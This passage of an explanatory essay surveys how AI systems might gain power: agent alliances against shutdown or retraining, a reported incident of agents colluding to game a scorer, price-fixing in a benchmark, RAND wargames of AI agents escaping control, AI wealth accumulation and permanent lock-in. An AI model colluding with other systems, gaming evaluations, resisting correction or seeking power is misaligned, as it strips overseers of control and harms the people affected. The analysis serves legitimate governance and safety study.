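Such systems might still share an interest in not being shut down or retrained, and could cooperate to prevent it even if they disagreed about everything else. Salib and Goldstein's game depends on this shared interest, since it treats AI as a single player that people threaten. The July agents also did not need deep loyalty to work together. They had different problems to solve, but the same trick would have helped them all. Wijk and colleagues used software to analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that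 joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and only 21 in helping other agents or the group. AI systems might also recruit one another without any common interest. OpenAI's agents did not reliably distrust goals that strangers passed to them, so one persuasive agent might win over many that had no reason of their own to join.

However, other AI systems can threaten an AI system, just as people can. If two systems with conflicting goals overthrew human control together, the stronger could then get rid of the weaker. The weaker system might do better to stay with people, who could promise to reward it for exposing the plot and whose courts might enforce that promise. A system that shares most of its maker's aims would have even less reason to join the plot. Agreements between AI systems can also break down over much smaller stakes, as the price-fixing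 agreement in Vending-Bench did.

Europe's socialist parties faced a similar choice in 1914. They had promised that workers would oppose a war between their countries, because workers everywhere had the same interests. When the war came, most of the parties supported their own governments. Their shared interest was not enough, because each party also had ties at home and could not be sure that the others would keep their word.

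An alliance among copies of one model is therefore easier to imagine than an alliance of all AI. The copies have the same training and may have the same goals, and a popular model can run as millions of copies. The two OpenAI models in the July attack did cooperate, but that is little evidence of what a Chinese model and an American one would do. The possibility that copies would ally gives governments another reason to buy from several makers, and to limit how the different systems can communicate.

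### What AI needs from the physical world

AI agents would need chips to run on, however many of them acted together, and large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking put xAI's Colossus 2 first among operating data centres, at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. Anyone who controls its power supply can stop everything running inside it.

Small groups of agents are harder to find. A server with eight advanced chips uses about 10 kilowatts, no more than a few busy households, and could sit in an ordinary office. But agents need to be numerous to become powerful. About 5.7 million agents, each earning $2 an hour, would match the sales of one of the world's largest companies. If fourteen of them shared each server, as in the earlier example, they would need about 407,000 servers and 4 gigawatts, more than four times the power of Colossus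 2. A server could probably run many more agents, but even with ten times as many on each, they would use about 400 megawatts in total.

The agents could spread this demand over thousands of accounts and many countries, so no single data centre looked suspicious. A government would then have to get cloud providers to work out which customers were agents, or cut off many innocent customers as well. It would also need other governments to help, because an order like the one that took Claude Fable 5 offline would not reach an open-weight model running abroad.

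The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. Printing the finest circuits requires machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all the high-speed memory these chips use. A few governments acting together could therefore stop AI agents from getting new chips, though doing so would badly damage their own economies.

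The chips that agents already had would keep working for a while. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, more than half of them caused by faults in the chips or their memory. At that rate, if every such fault ruined a chip, about a tenth of the chips would be lost in a year and half in about seven years. Most faults do less harm, but pumps, cables and transformers fail too, and somebody has to replace them. AI agents that drove away every technician could survive for months or perhaps years, but they would steadily weaken.

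All this gives states a strong position if they are willing to use it. A government that cut the power to its largest data centres might also shut down its own hospitals and banks. The agents might be safer making themselves too useful to switch off than trying to defend the machines by force.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercises

In spring 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, began testing how officials might respond if AI agents got out of control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called "Robot Insurgency". In each run, between 11 and 14 people played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. Seven of the 50 players had experience at about that level, and one group consisted mostly of junior analysts.

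The scenario begins after a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. In Los Angeles, 26 people are dead, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

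The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If AI agents had launched it, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. Because the United States could hardly do both, the players also looked for measures that would help no matter who was responsible, such as protecting military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

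All four groups wanted to strike back once they knew that AI agents were to blame, but they did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. In the two groups that discussed the public's role, some players thought civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous, while others feared civilians would destroy equipment the country needed to recover.

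The players also found that the government lacked much of what they wanted to use:

- It could not quickly identify the attacker or analyse an unfamiliar AI model. Most of the experts who could do this worked for private companies.
- It had no good way to shut down only the dangerous machines, and no list of the infrastructure most at risk.
- It needed communications that the agents could not have compromised, and backups for services such as finance, food and health care.
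- It had no back channel to China for this kind of emergency, and no plan ready for any of it.

The exercises cannot show who would win, because RAND assumed that the agents had already spread across the world. Agents would have to find enough compute to spread while companies and governments were trying to remove them. But the July attack suggests that the players were right to worry about identifying the attacker. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face the next day as an ordinary customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. The two companies worked out what had happened on 20 July, after comparing the stolen credentials each had found. In RAND's scenario, those four days would be more than half the time between the first attack and the news that AI was behind it.

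### How the East India Company gained an army and lost it

Company-states show what can happen when an organisation created by a state becomes as strong as a state. Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. From the 1660s, royal charters also let it fortify its settlements, raise troops and make war on non-Christian rulers. At first this did not make it very powerful. In 1686 it went to war with the Mughal Empire, which ruled most of India, and lost. It had to ask the emperor's pardon and pay a fine before it could trade again.

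By the 1750s the Mughal empire had broken up into rival states. At Plassey in 1757, about 3,000 of the Company's troops defeated the much larger army of the ruler of Bengal, largely because one of his commanders had agreed to betray him. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, too weak to refuse, gave the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces, home to perhaps 20 million people. The taxes paid for soldiers, who conquered more land for the Company to tax. Its army grew from about 3,000 men in 1750 to about 200,000 in 1803, when it was, by common estimates, twice as large as Britain's own.

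Parliament took these powers back in stages, often when the Company needed something. In 1773 the Company was close to bankruptcy, and Parliament lent it £1.4 million and began to supervise how it governed. A bill to put it under public commissioners failed in 1783 when the king turned the House of Lords against it. A milder act the next year gave a government board control over the Company's political and military decisions. Its charter then came up for renewal every twenty years, and Parliament used the renewals to end the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and all its remaining trade in 1833. In 1857 many of the Company's Indian soldiers rebelled. Parliament gave its territory and army to the Crown the next year, and the Company closed in 1874.

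### What carries over to AI

The East India Company's power was always delegated, because Parliament could change or end its charter. But Parliament took 85 years to recover all of that power, and for much of that period British officials and investors profited from the existing arrangement. A government could similarly keep every legal right over a company's AI agents and still put off using them for decades.

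Distance made the Company hard to supervise. A letter from London took about six months to reach India, and the Company's officials there started wars that its directors did not want. AI agents are similarly hard to supervise because they work quickly. In the week before OpenAI noticed them, its agents could do more than an inspector could read in a year. Agents could also multiply much faster than the Company's army, which grew by about 8% a year in its best half-century. The profitable agents in the earlier example grew by 6% a day. A government that needed even a year to respond might be too late.

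Parliament could control the East India Company without fighting its army in India, because the Company's directors, shareholders and lenders were in London. Governments have a similar hold over AI agents that belong to a company, since the company has an address and bank accounts. A sovereign agent might have neither, and it might never need a loan or a new charter, so governments would have fewer chances to bargain with it.

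The people who worked for the Company also made the transfer in 1858 easier. Some of its European soldiers protested and took their discharge, but most of its staff changed employer, because they had careers and pensions to consider and many were already loyal to the Crown. A government that seized a data centre could not count on the agents inside to serve it. But it could erase them and run a different model on the same chips, which is much easier than replacing an army.

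The East India Company's successes in India are the more worrying precedent. It lost to a united empire in 1690 but won later when its opponents were divided, with help from local allies and bankers who expected to gain from its victory. AI agents too weak to resist every government might survive under the protection of one, in return for cheap labour or help against its enemies. A group of agents would have few places to go if the major powers agreed to cut it off, but each power might be tempted to keep the agents for itself.

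### How robots could change the answer

States have the advantage mainly because AI still needs people to do physical work. Robots could reduce that advantage, starting with repairs. A machine that could replace a faulty chip or a broken pump would let agents keep a data centre running after the technicians had left. The agents would still need electricity, and later new chips, so robots would also have to run power stations, factories and mines.

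Factories worldwide had more than 4.5 million industrial robots at the end of 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most stay in one place and repeat a few movements. At the Japanese company Fanuc, robots have assembled other robots for weeks at a time with nobody on shift, but people still deliver the parts and fix what breaks. Repair is harder to automate than assembly, because every breakdown is a little different.

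Progress in robotics might make little difference to who holds power until quite late. If robots did 95% of the work of making and powering chips, people could still stop the whole process by refusing to do the rest. Once robots could do that too, people would lose this leverage all at once. States could also use robots to guard power stations, search data centres and repair damage after an attack, but this would strengthen a state only if the AI systems controlling the robots took its side.

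A government could keep its advantage by making sure some essential step still needed people, such as starting a power station or installing new chips. But it would be under pressure to automate that step too if rival countries had automated everything.

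## How wealth and influence would be divided once AI does most work

People keep some leverage over governments, companies and AI agents as long as essential work needs human labour. If AI and robots could do nearly all of that work, most income would go to whoever owned the machines. Economists divide a country's income into a labour share, which people earn by working, and a capital share, which goes to the owners of things like buildings, equipment and software. Full automation would shift income from labour to capital, but the size of the shift and who would own the capital are disputed.

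### Wages when compute can do any job

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which enough compute can do any kind of work. Compute is limited in the model, and chips that are keeping a firm's accounts cannot design drugs at the same time, so a human accountant still saves the economy some compute. Restrepo, a Yale economist, discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

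His model separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while live music probably isn't. As compute becomes abundant, it pays to automate every bottleneck, because any that people did alone would hold back everything else. People might keep some of the supplementary work. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

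Y = A(Q + H)

Here Q is the stock of compute, H is the compute needed to replace every worker, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Workers receive H/(Q + H) of all income.

Suppose replacing every worker would take 100 units of compute. When the economy has 100 units, workers earn half of all income. When it has 900, they earn 10%, and when it has 9,900, they earn 1%. Their total pay is the same each time, so they don't become any poorer. Their share falls because the rest of the economy grows.

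Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. If they did not, some of them could set up a separate economy without AI and produce what they used to. Individual workers could still earn much less. If compute is plentiful and AI learns to do the last task in a worker's occupation, her wage drops suddenly to the cost of the compute that can replace her. If compute is scarce, the change is gradual.

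The separate economy would need land and energy, and the owners of AI might have bid up the price of both. Restrepo accepts that his argument about wages fails if such resources are scarce. He replies that wages and rents together would still rise. However, a rise in the combined total would not help a worker who owned no land.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that he compares full automation with a world that has none. Today's workers already live with some automation, and it is unclear whether they would gain from the rest. They also doubt that compute will keep growing so easily. Yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. They cite a study of jobs that computer vision could already do, which found that employing people to do them would stay cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation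 halved every year. These objections mostly concern how long the change would take. A more damaging objection is that the model assumes competitive markets, but the owners of AI might gain enough political power to pay workers less than their work is worth.

### Who would own the machines

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ask who would receive all this income. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to keep growing unless something like a war or heavy taxation interrupts it, because the rich save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think this has not been true so far. A worker has two hands, so a third hammer is of little use to her. When the rich buy more hammers, each hammer earns less and the worker's time becomes more valuable. This has helped to keep capital's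 share of income in the developed world between about 20% and 40%. Robots don't need a worker to hold them, so buying more robots would not raise wages in the same way, and Piketty's argument could become true.

Capital is divided much less equally than income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the public shares held by households, and the poorer half own 1%. Many families' main asset is a house, which would not contribute to making robots.

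Differences in saving would then lead to large differences in wealth. Suppose two families each have $1 million and earn 10% a year on it. One spends half its income and the other spends a tenth. After 50 years the first has about $11 million and the second about $74 million, and no child of the first family can close the gap by working hard. Poor countries would have a similar problem. They have been catching up by giving their workers better equipment, which would stop helping if the equipment no longer needed workers.

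*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), an essay in the economics newsletter Economic Forces, objects that the labour share is unlikely to fall to zero. For that to happen, unless labour became worthless, capital would have to keep growing without limit, but people invest only if they expect a good enough return. An AI chip might lose 30% of its value in a year because a better one comes out. If savers also want 3% for waiting, each new chip has to earn 33% a year, however many chips there already are. Once returns fell below that, investment would level off, perhaps with capital receiving 70% or 80% of income.

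This is a good reason to doubt the most extreme forecast. But when a chip loses value because its successor does more for the same money, that is also a sign that capital is getting cheaper to accumulate. And even if workers still earned 20% or 30% of income, they would have lost much of their economic leverage.

Trammell and Patel want a steep worldwide tax on capital, with large inheritances taxed most heavily. A single country could not easily do this alone. If two countries started with equal capital and investors put all their new money into the one with lower taxes, that country would have twice as much capital as the other after around a decade if investors earned 5% a year, or within a year if they earned 100%. Economic Forces replies that people could avoid even a worldwide tax by saving less, which would leave firms with fewer machines and lower the wages of those still working.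 This would be a serious problem while most people live on wages, but it would matter less once few people do. By then, a government that still wanted to provide generous incomes could fund them with a small tax.

### Oil states and the intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine doubt that governments would still want to share the wealth. Their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares AI to oil, arguing that a government living on income from AI would need healthy, educated taxpayers even less than an oil-rich rentier state does. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of the series, focuses less on inequality between people than on the risk that society would have fewer reasons to care about people at all, while those already in power would become more effective and harder to remove. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar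 comparison when they describe how changes in the economy and the state reinforce each other.

Political scientists have argued about the "resource curse" for decades. In 2001 Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that their governments used the money to keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Countries with weak institutions may instead have been more likely to become dependent on oil. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the harm began in the 1970s, when governments took over oil industries from foreign companies. Before that, much of the money never reached the rulers.

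Botswana is one exception. It has relied heavily on diamonds but has held competitive elections since independence in 1966, and its ruling party handed over power when it lost in 2024. Thad Dunning has argued that oil can even help democracy in very unequal countries, because the rich have less to fear from voters when oil pays for public services. Kuwait gives its citizens free health care and secure government jobs, but its emir suspended parliament in 2024. In Equatorial Guinea, the ruling family has become very rich from oil while most people have stayed poor.

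Oil states, which need their citizens less, have treated them in very different ways, and the institutions they had before the oil money arrived seem to make a large difference. But these governments still needed officials and soldiers, so the danger from AI that could replace both may be greater than their history suggests. The comparison may also mislead because an AI company, unlike an oil well, can lobby the government that taxes it.

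Trammell and Patel suggest that people could keep political power even if their work is no longer needed, because they could still cause destruction. AI might help many more people make biological weapons. They hope that a less dangerous version of this leverage could be enough to give everyone a say. One reader of their essay objected that such weapons threaten people much more than a state that runs on machines, and would give the state a strong reason to control or reduce its population. The reader's argument is stronger, because a government is more likely to respond to a million people who could spread a virus by watching them than by giving them the vote.

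### How long AI would take to own half of all capital

Trammell and Patel's argument about families applies to any owner that saves more than others, including an AI system if the law let it own property. Suppose AI systems hold a share a of all capital, and their holdings grow faster than everyone else's by a gap g each year. After t years, their share a(t) satisfies

a(t) / (1 − a(t)) = a / (1 − a) × e^(gt)

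They own half when the left side equals 1, which takes

t = ln((1 − a) / a) / g

If they start with 0.01%, everyone else has 9,999 times as much, and the natural logarithm of 9,999 is about 9.21. Dividing by 0.05 gives 184 years for a gap of 5 percentage points, and dividing by 0.20 gives 46 years for a gap of 20 percentage points.

| AI systems' share of capital | Years at a 5-point gap | Years at a 20-point gap |
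|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92 | 23 |
| 10% | 140 | 35 |
| 50% | 184 | 46 |

AI systems would spend half of the time increasing their share of wealth from 0.01% to 1%, so their wealth could look unimportant for decades. But even 0.01% is a large sum. Households worldwide own very roughly $500 trillion, so that share would be about $50 billion. More than 11 million agents would each have to save 50 cents an hour to accumulate that much in a year, and competition might leave them with nothing to save.

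AI systems' wealth could grow faster than people's even if they were no better at investing, because people spend some of their wealth on themselves. The blog Astral Codex Ten summarises an argument that everyone will have about equally good AI advisers and so earn the same return, which would keep each fortune's share of total wealth where it started. That follows only if everyone also spends the same fraction of their wealth. If people spend 5% each year and AI systems reinvest everything, the AI systems' wealth would grow 5 percentage points faster each year even with equal returns. A 20-point gap would require AI systems to earn much better returns for decades, or the economy to grow so fast that people could afford to spend a fifth of their wealth every year.

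An extra annual tax of 2% on AI-held wealth would narrow a 5-point gap to 3 points and delay the halfway point from 184 years to 307. With a 20-point gap, the same tax would delay it by only five years. If the government spends all the revenue, the AI share still rises towards 100%, only more slowly. If it invests the revenue for people, the AI share settles at 1 − τ/g, where τ is the tax rate and g is the gap. For a 2% tax and a 5-point gap, that is 60%. With the revenue invested this way, a tax of at least half the gap would stop AI systems from ever owning more than half of all wealth.

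A legal limit on what all AI systems together may own would stop the growth at that limit. A limit on each agent would do much less, because an agent that reached it could start a copy of itself. Governments could also confiscate the wealth. Taking nine-tenths of it early on would set AI systems back about 46 years at a 5-point gap, but less than 12 years at a 20-point gap. If governments had a 1% chance each year of confiscating everything, the wealth would have about a 16% chance of lasting 184 years and a 63% chance of lasting 46.

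### Whether people lose power when AI gains it

AI systems could come to own half of all capital without making anyone poor. If AI systems took 184 years to own as much as people do, and people's wealth grew by 2% a year, that wealth would be nearly 40 times larger by then. Whether people would have lost power depends on how power is defined.

Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes "power-to", the ability to do things, from "power-over", the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. A scientist who cures a disease gains power-to, and so do her patients. Power-over always has somebody on the other end. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money and technology help with almost any goal, which is a claim about power-to. So it does not follow directly that people must lose power if AI gains it. Bales, a philosopher then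 at Oxford, describes three ways in which they might:

- Domination: AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- Incapacitation: people can no longer build good lives, for instance because they cannot get food, shelter or company.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

The people who became 40 times richer might be disenfranchised, though they would not be incapacitated. Bales imagines a more extreme version, in which people keep most of the Earth and AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy.

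Bales finds two better arguments that AI power would harm people. AI systems might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. This requires AI that is strong enough to control people but still has a use for them or something to fear from them. Bales calls this range the "Goldilocks zone" and is unsure whether it exists. Even within it, AI systems might get more from people by trading with them than by using force.

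AI systems might also harm people just by taking land, energy and materials that people need. A system could do this even if its goals had nothing to do with people, so the danger does not depend on a Goldilocks zone, but it does depend on what those goals are. A system that gives advice about a single share purchase needs very little, while one with what Bales calls "broadly-scoped" goals, which cover long periods and large areas, might always need more. Bales thinks the evidence that AI will have such goals is speculative, and leaves the question open.

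However, the wealth calculation gives some reason to worry about this. An AI system that reinvests everything for 46 years already behaves as if it has a broadly scoped goal. Most AI systems might have very modest goals, but the few that aimed to accumulate wealth without limit would be the most likely to end up with most of the capital.

### Whether the strong would honour the property of the weak

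The economist Robin Hanson thinks people could live safely alongside much more capable machines if both obeyed the same law. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he argues that it matters more that robots obey the law than that they share people's values. Robots would need property and contracts to deal with one another, so seizing people's savings would weaken the rules that protected the robots' own property. Hanson has compared people in such a world to retirees, who own a great deal and could not defend it by force, yet hardly anyone thinks of robbing them as a group. People who had invested before their wages fell could live comfortably on a small part of a huge economy.

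The essay *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, calls it unwise to expect today's property rights to survive superintelligent AI. It quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. The essay suggests that AI systems might agree to respect one another's property while taking people's, just as rich groups that lacked power have often had their property taken.

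Governments have seized property selectively before. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee territory. Georgia gave away the land by lottery anyway, and in 1838 the army forced the Cherokee out. During the First World War the American government seized German-owned businesses, including the American branch of the drug company Bayer, and sold many of them. In both cases, other owners in the United States went on trusting their titles because the law clearly identified whose property was at risk, and it could identify human owners just as clearly.

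Retirees also have protections that people might lack in a world run by AI. They can vote, they have children, and nearly everyone expects to be old one day, whereas AI systems would not become human. Hanson's argument is strongest if people and AI systems own assets jointly, for example through the same companies and pension funds, so that an attack on one group's property would disrupt the other's business.

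His argument also becomes stronger as people's share shrinks. If people owned 1% of an economy that grew by 20% a year, AI systems would gain as much from less than three weeks of growth as from taking everything people had. They might not think the seizure worth the trouble, unless they wanted something specific, such as the land people lived on. The temptation would be greater earlier, when people still owned much of the capital but could no longer defend it.

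## Whether a distribution of power could become permanent

Every distribution of power so far has eventually changed, and one shaped by AI might too. AI systems might respect people's property for a century and then stop. A dictator who seized a country with their help might lose it, or die and leave it to someone kinder. But some writers think AI could remove the usual reasons for change, so that whoever held power afterwards might keep it for thousands or even millions of years. They use the term "lock-in" for when a feature of society, such as who rules or which values the rulers hold, stays fixed for a very long time.

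### Why past orders ended

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the most detailed case that lock-in is possible. It looks at why governments have not lasted.

Many governments have fallen to foreign enemies. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before it lost World War II, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies invaded. Foreigners can also weaken a government by living better than its subjects do. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people elsewhere were visibly richer and happier. A world government would face neither threat, because there would be no foreign countries.

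Other governments changed when their leaders died. Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. AI could remove this source of change, because AI systems don't age and might help to find treatments that stop people ageing. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Most dictators evidently lose power before they die of old age, so a cure for ageing would do little to extend the rule of a dictator who could still be removed in a coup.

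Coups and revolts have ended many governments, but they would be much less of a threat to a ruler whose soldiers and officials were obedient AI systems.

Beliefs change too, often because of new technology. Farming favoured more hierarchical societies, and printing helped to spread Protestantism. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect technology to stop changing beliefs once people have invented everything important, though that could be very far off. Values can also outlive the institutions that produced them. *Position* (2026), a paper on the values AI should promote, cites research showing that families, friends and the media keep passing them down. A new regime would therefore rule people who had learned the old values. It might have to wait generations for those values to change, or it could rely on AI systems whose values it had chosen.

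### How AI could preserve a goal

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They ask what AGI would make possible, such as a permanent ban on weapons of mass destruction, and say much less about what is likely.

A written treaty would preserve the words of the ban, but not how its drafters would have judged weapons nobody had yet imagined. The drafters could train an AI system to understand the ban, discuss hundreds of difficult cases with it, and store the trained system. Stored data can develop errors, but a computer can compare several copies and keep whatever most of them contain. If each copy has a 1% chance of an error at a given point, a majority of three will be wrong about once in 3,400 times, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. Keeping copies in different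 countries would also protect against a local fire or earthquake.

AI systems would then apply the ban. What they learned as they worked might gradually change their goals. To prevent that, the institution could store the original system and start fresh copies of it for each hard case. It could present the facts to each copy in a different order and follow the majority. It could also reset its working systems often and have other systems supervise them. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares consulting the original system to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

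Finally, the institution would have to stop anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume it has uncontested military and economic power, and think it would then need to prevent others from building hugely destructive weapons, creating a rival of similar strength, or settling parts of space beyond its reach. At the extreme, it could assign an AI system to watch each person. By their estimate, renting computing power comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times world output. A hundredfold fall in price would bring this to $7 trillion, which a richer world could afford. They expect much less surveillance to be enough.

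The argument therefore requires AGI, a way to give it the intended goals, and support for the institution from a large majority of the world's economic and military power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider their claims about storage and defence solid, but they are less sure that AI systems would keep their goals. They are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop developing altogether. Barring an encounter with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

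### A single power at the top

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. It could even be a moral code, if its followers favoured one another so strongly that everyone else had to adopt it.

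A singleton could prevent arms races and other problems that independent states struggle to solve. But if it became cruel or incompetent, nobody could emigrate, and there would be no better-run country to invade it or set an example for reformers. Bostrom thinks life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, partly because human societies have grown from bands into states and international bodies. He says a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if it had good enough surveillance and mind control.

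The growth of states over thousands of years is weaker evidence than it looks, because empires have also broken up and the number of independent countries has more than doubled since 1945. None of these changes shows whether a world government could last once it existed.

### How small the yearly risk would have to be

If an order has the same chance r of ending every year, its chance of lasting t years is

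(1 − r)^t

At a yearly risk of 1%, which sounds safe, the order has an even chance of ending within 69 years.

| Yearly chance of ending | Years until the chance of survival falls to half | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 90% |
| 0.007% | about 10,000 | 93% |

A distribution of power has an even chance of lasting 10,000 years if its risk of ending in any given year is about 0.007%, or one in 14,000. That is the total risk from all causes, so seven unrelated dangers with a yearly risk of 0.001% each would add up to it.

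Natural disasters would be a small part of the total risk. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance of destroying civilisation for good this century. That is roughly 0.0001% a year, less than 2% of the annual risk the order could withstand. The rest would come from war, rebellion, bad decisions and faults in the AI systems. Automation could reduce the danger from disloyal soldiers, and backups could reduce the danger from accidents. But eliminating one danger would not help much if another stayed at 1%.

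The rulers also could not check that they had made their order permanent. An order that had already lasted 1,000 years might still have a 0.1% chance of ending each year, since more than a third of orders with that risk would last that long.

However, the risk does not have to start low. MacAskill describes a government that secures its power for 10 years, uses them to secure the next 20, and then uses those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Longer periods are not enough by themselves. To use invented percentages, if the government had a 10% chance of falling in each period, it would have only a 35% chance of surviving the first ten periods, which total 10,230 years, and it would almost certainly fall eventually. But if the chance were 10% in the first period and halved in each later one, the government would have about an 81% chance of never falling. To reach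 escape velocity, the rulers must keep finding ways to reduce the yearly risk faster than the periods lengthen.

### What could still go wrong

The order has to get rid of its rivals before the rest of the argument applies. Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, points out that immortality does not give anyone control of the world, since immortal beings can still compete with one another. He thinks a takeover would require one AI system to suddenly become far more capable than all others, which he doubts will happen. He also estimates that even a successful world government would meet alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Over 10,000 years aliens hardly matter, but competition does, because no competing power can stop technological change to protect its values without falling behind.

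Cyberattacks could also threaten an order with no outside rivals. If the whole world ran on one system, an attacker who found a flaw could exploit it everywhere. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say this risk is their main uncertainty about how much control the institution would need.

Hanson also doubts that an institution's values stay the same just because it lasts a long time. Cities, nations and firms can survive for centuries while their values change greatly. Software "rots" even when every copy is perfect, usually because the computers and other programs around it have changed. A perfectly stored goal could have the same problem. Resetting a system would help, but it would also erase information about recent events, and restoring that information could change the system's goals again. An institution could avoid these changes by forbidding new technology and philosophical debate. That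 might work for a singleton on Earth, but it would leave no way to escape when the Sun eventually made the planet uninhabitable.

Checking copies against one another cannot reveal a mistake that was in the original. If the founders trained the system badly, or somebody gave it a hidden loyalty, all five copies would agree on the wrong answer. Some mistakes would make the order harsher without weakening it, and the error correction would preserve them. Others could make the order collapse, because every copy would fail in the same situation. Ireland's potato crop had a similar weakness in the 1840s. Most of the country's poor depended on a single variety, and when a blight that could kill it arrived, the crop failed across the country.

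Disputes over meaning may be harder still to prevent. Madison and Hamilton both helped draft the US Constitution in 1787, but by 1791 they disagreed about whether it allowed Congress to create a national bank. Madison said it did not, but as president in 1816 he signed a law creating one, because the country had by then accepted that such a bank was lawful. Consulting him would not have settled the matter, since his answer would have depended on when he was asked. An institution can always choose one interpreter and obey it, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest. This would end the dispute but would not show that the interpreter was right, and whoever chose the interpreter would have a great deal of power over the result.

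The argument therefore supports the claim that AI could make an order far more durable than any before it. It supports figures such as a trillion years much less strongly, because an order lasting that long would have to avoid kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

### Lasting influence without permanence

MacAskill thinks it is better to ask about "persistent path-dependence" than about exact permanence. If lock-in means that change is impossible, a dictator who could free his subjects at any time, but never does, has not locked them in. An event has persistent path-dependence if it could easily have gone differently, if its results last for a meaningful part of civilisation's future, and if they predictably make that future better or worse. For example, if the United States or China came to dominate the world through AI, the winner's government might change completely over the centuries,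 but the world might still differ from the one its rival would have made.

This is easier to believe than a government that never changes, but harder to test, because almost any event has distant effects, and MacAskill has to show that we can predict whether they are good. In an earlier book, he compared society to molten glass that people can still shape but that will eventually set. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical post on the blog Crooked Timber, calls the idea that society starts out flexible and later becomes rigid contentious. MacAskill accepts that history has constantly changed, but replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably before it settles. The comparison shows that past change does not rule out future stability, but it does not show that history will settle.

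### Four ways power might settle

| End state | What would keep it in place | What could end it | Whether people could change course |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dominant AI bloc | Copied goals and no strong rivals | Drift, or a split among the AI systems | Only if the bloc allowed it |
| Institutions no one steers | Competition and dependence on AI | Joint action, collapse or a takeover | Yes at first, but less as skills disappear |
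| A small human ruling group | Obedient AI and longer lives | Quarrels, accidents or a change of mind | Only through the rulers |
| A lasting balance among states, firms and AI systems | Strong defences and enforceable treaties | One member's breakthrough | Yes, at least in the freer countries |

A dominant AI bloc could be the most stable of the four, because it could copy its members and would not need human soldiers or workers. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not discuss whether AI systems that had seized power against their makers' wishes could build stable institutions. Such systems would need to build successors that shared their goals, which their own makers had failed to do. They could avoid this problem by never building better systems, but then they would stagnate. Life under a bloc might not be harsh. Bostrom imagines a machine that guarantees security and otherwise stays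 out of sight. People could change much about how they lived, but they could not remove the machine.

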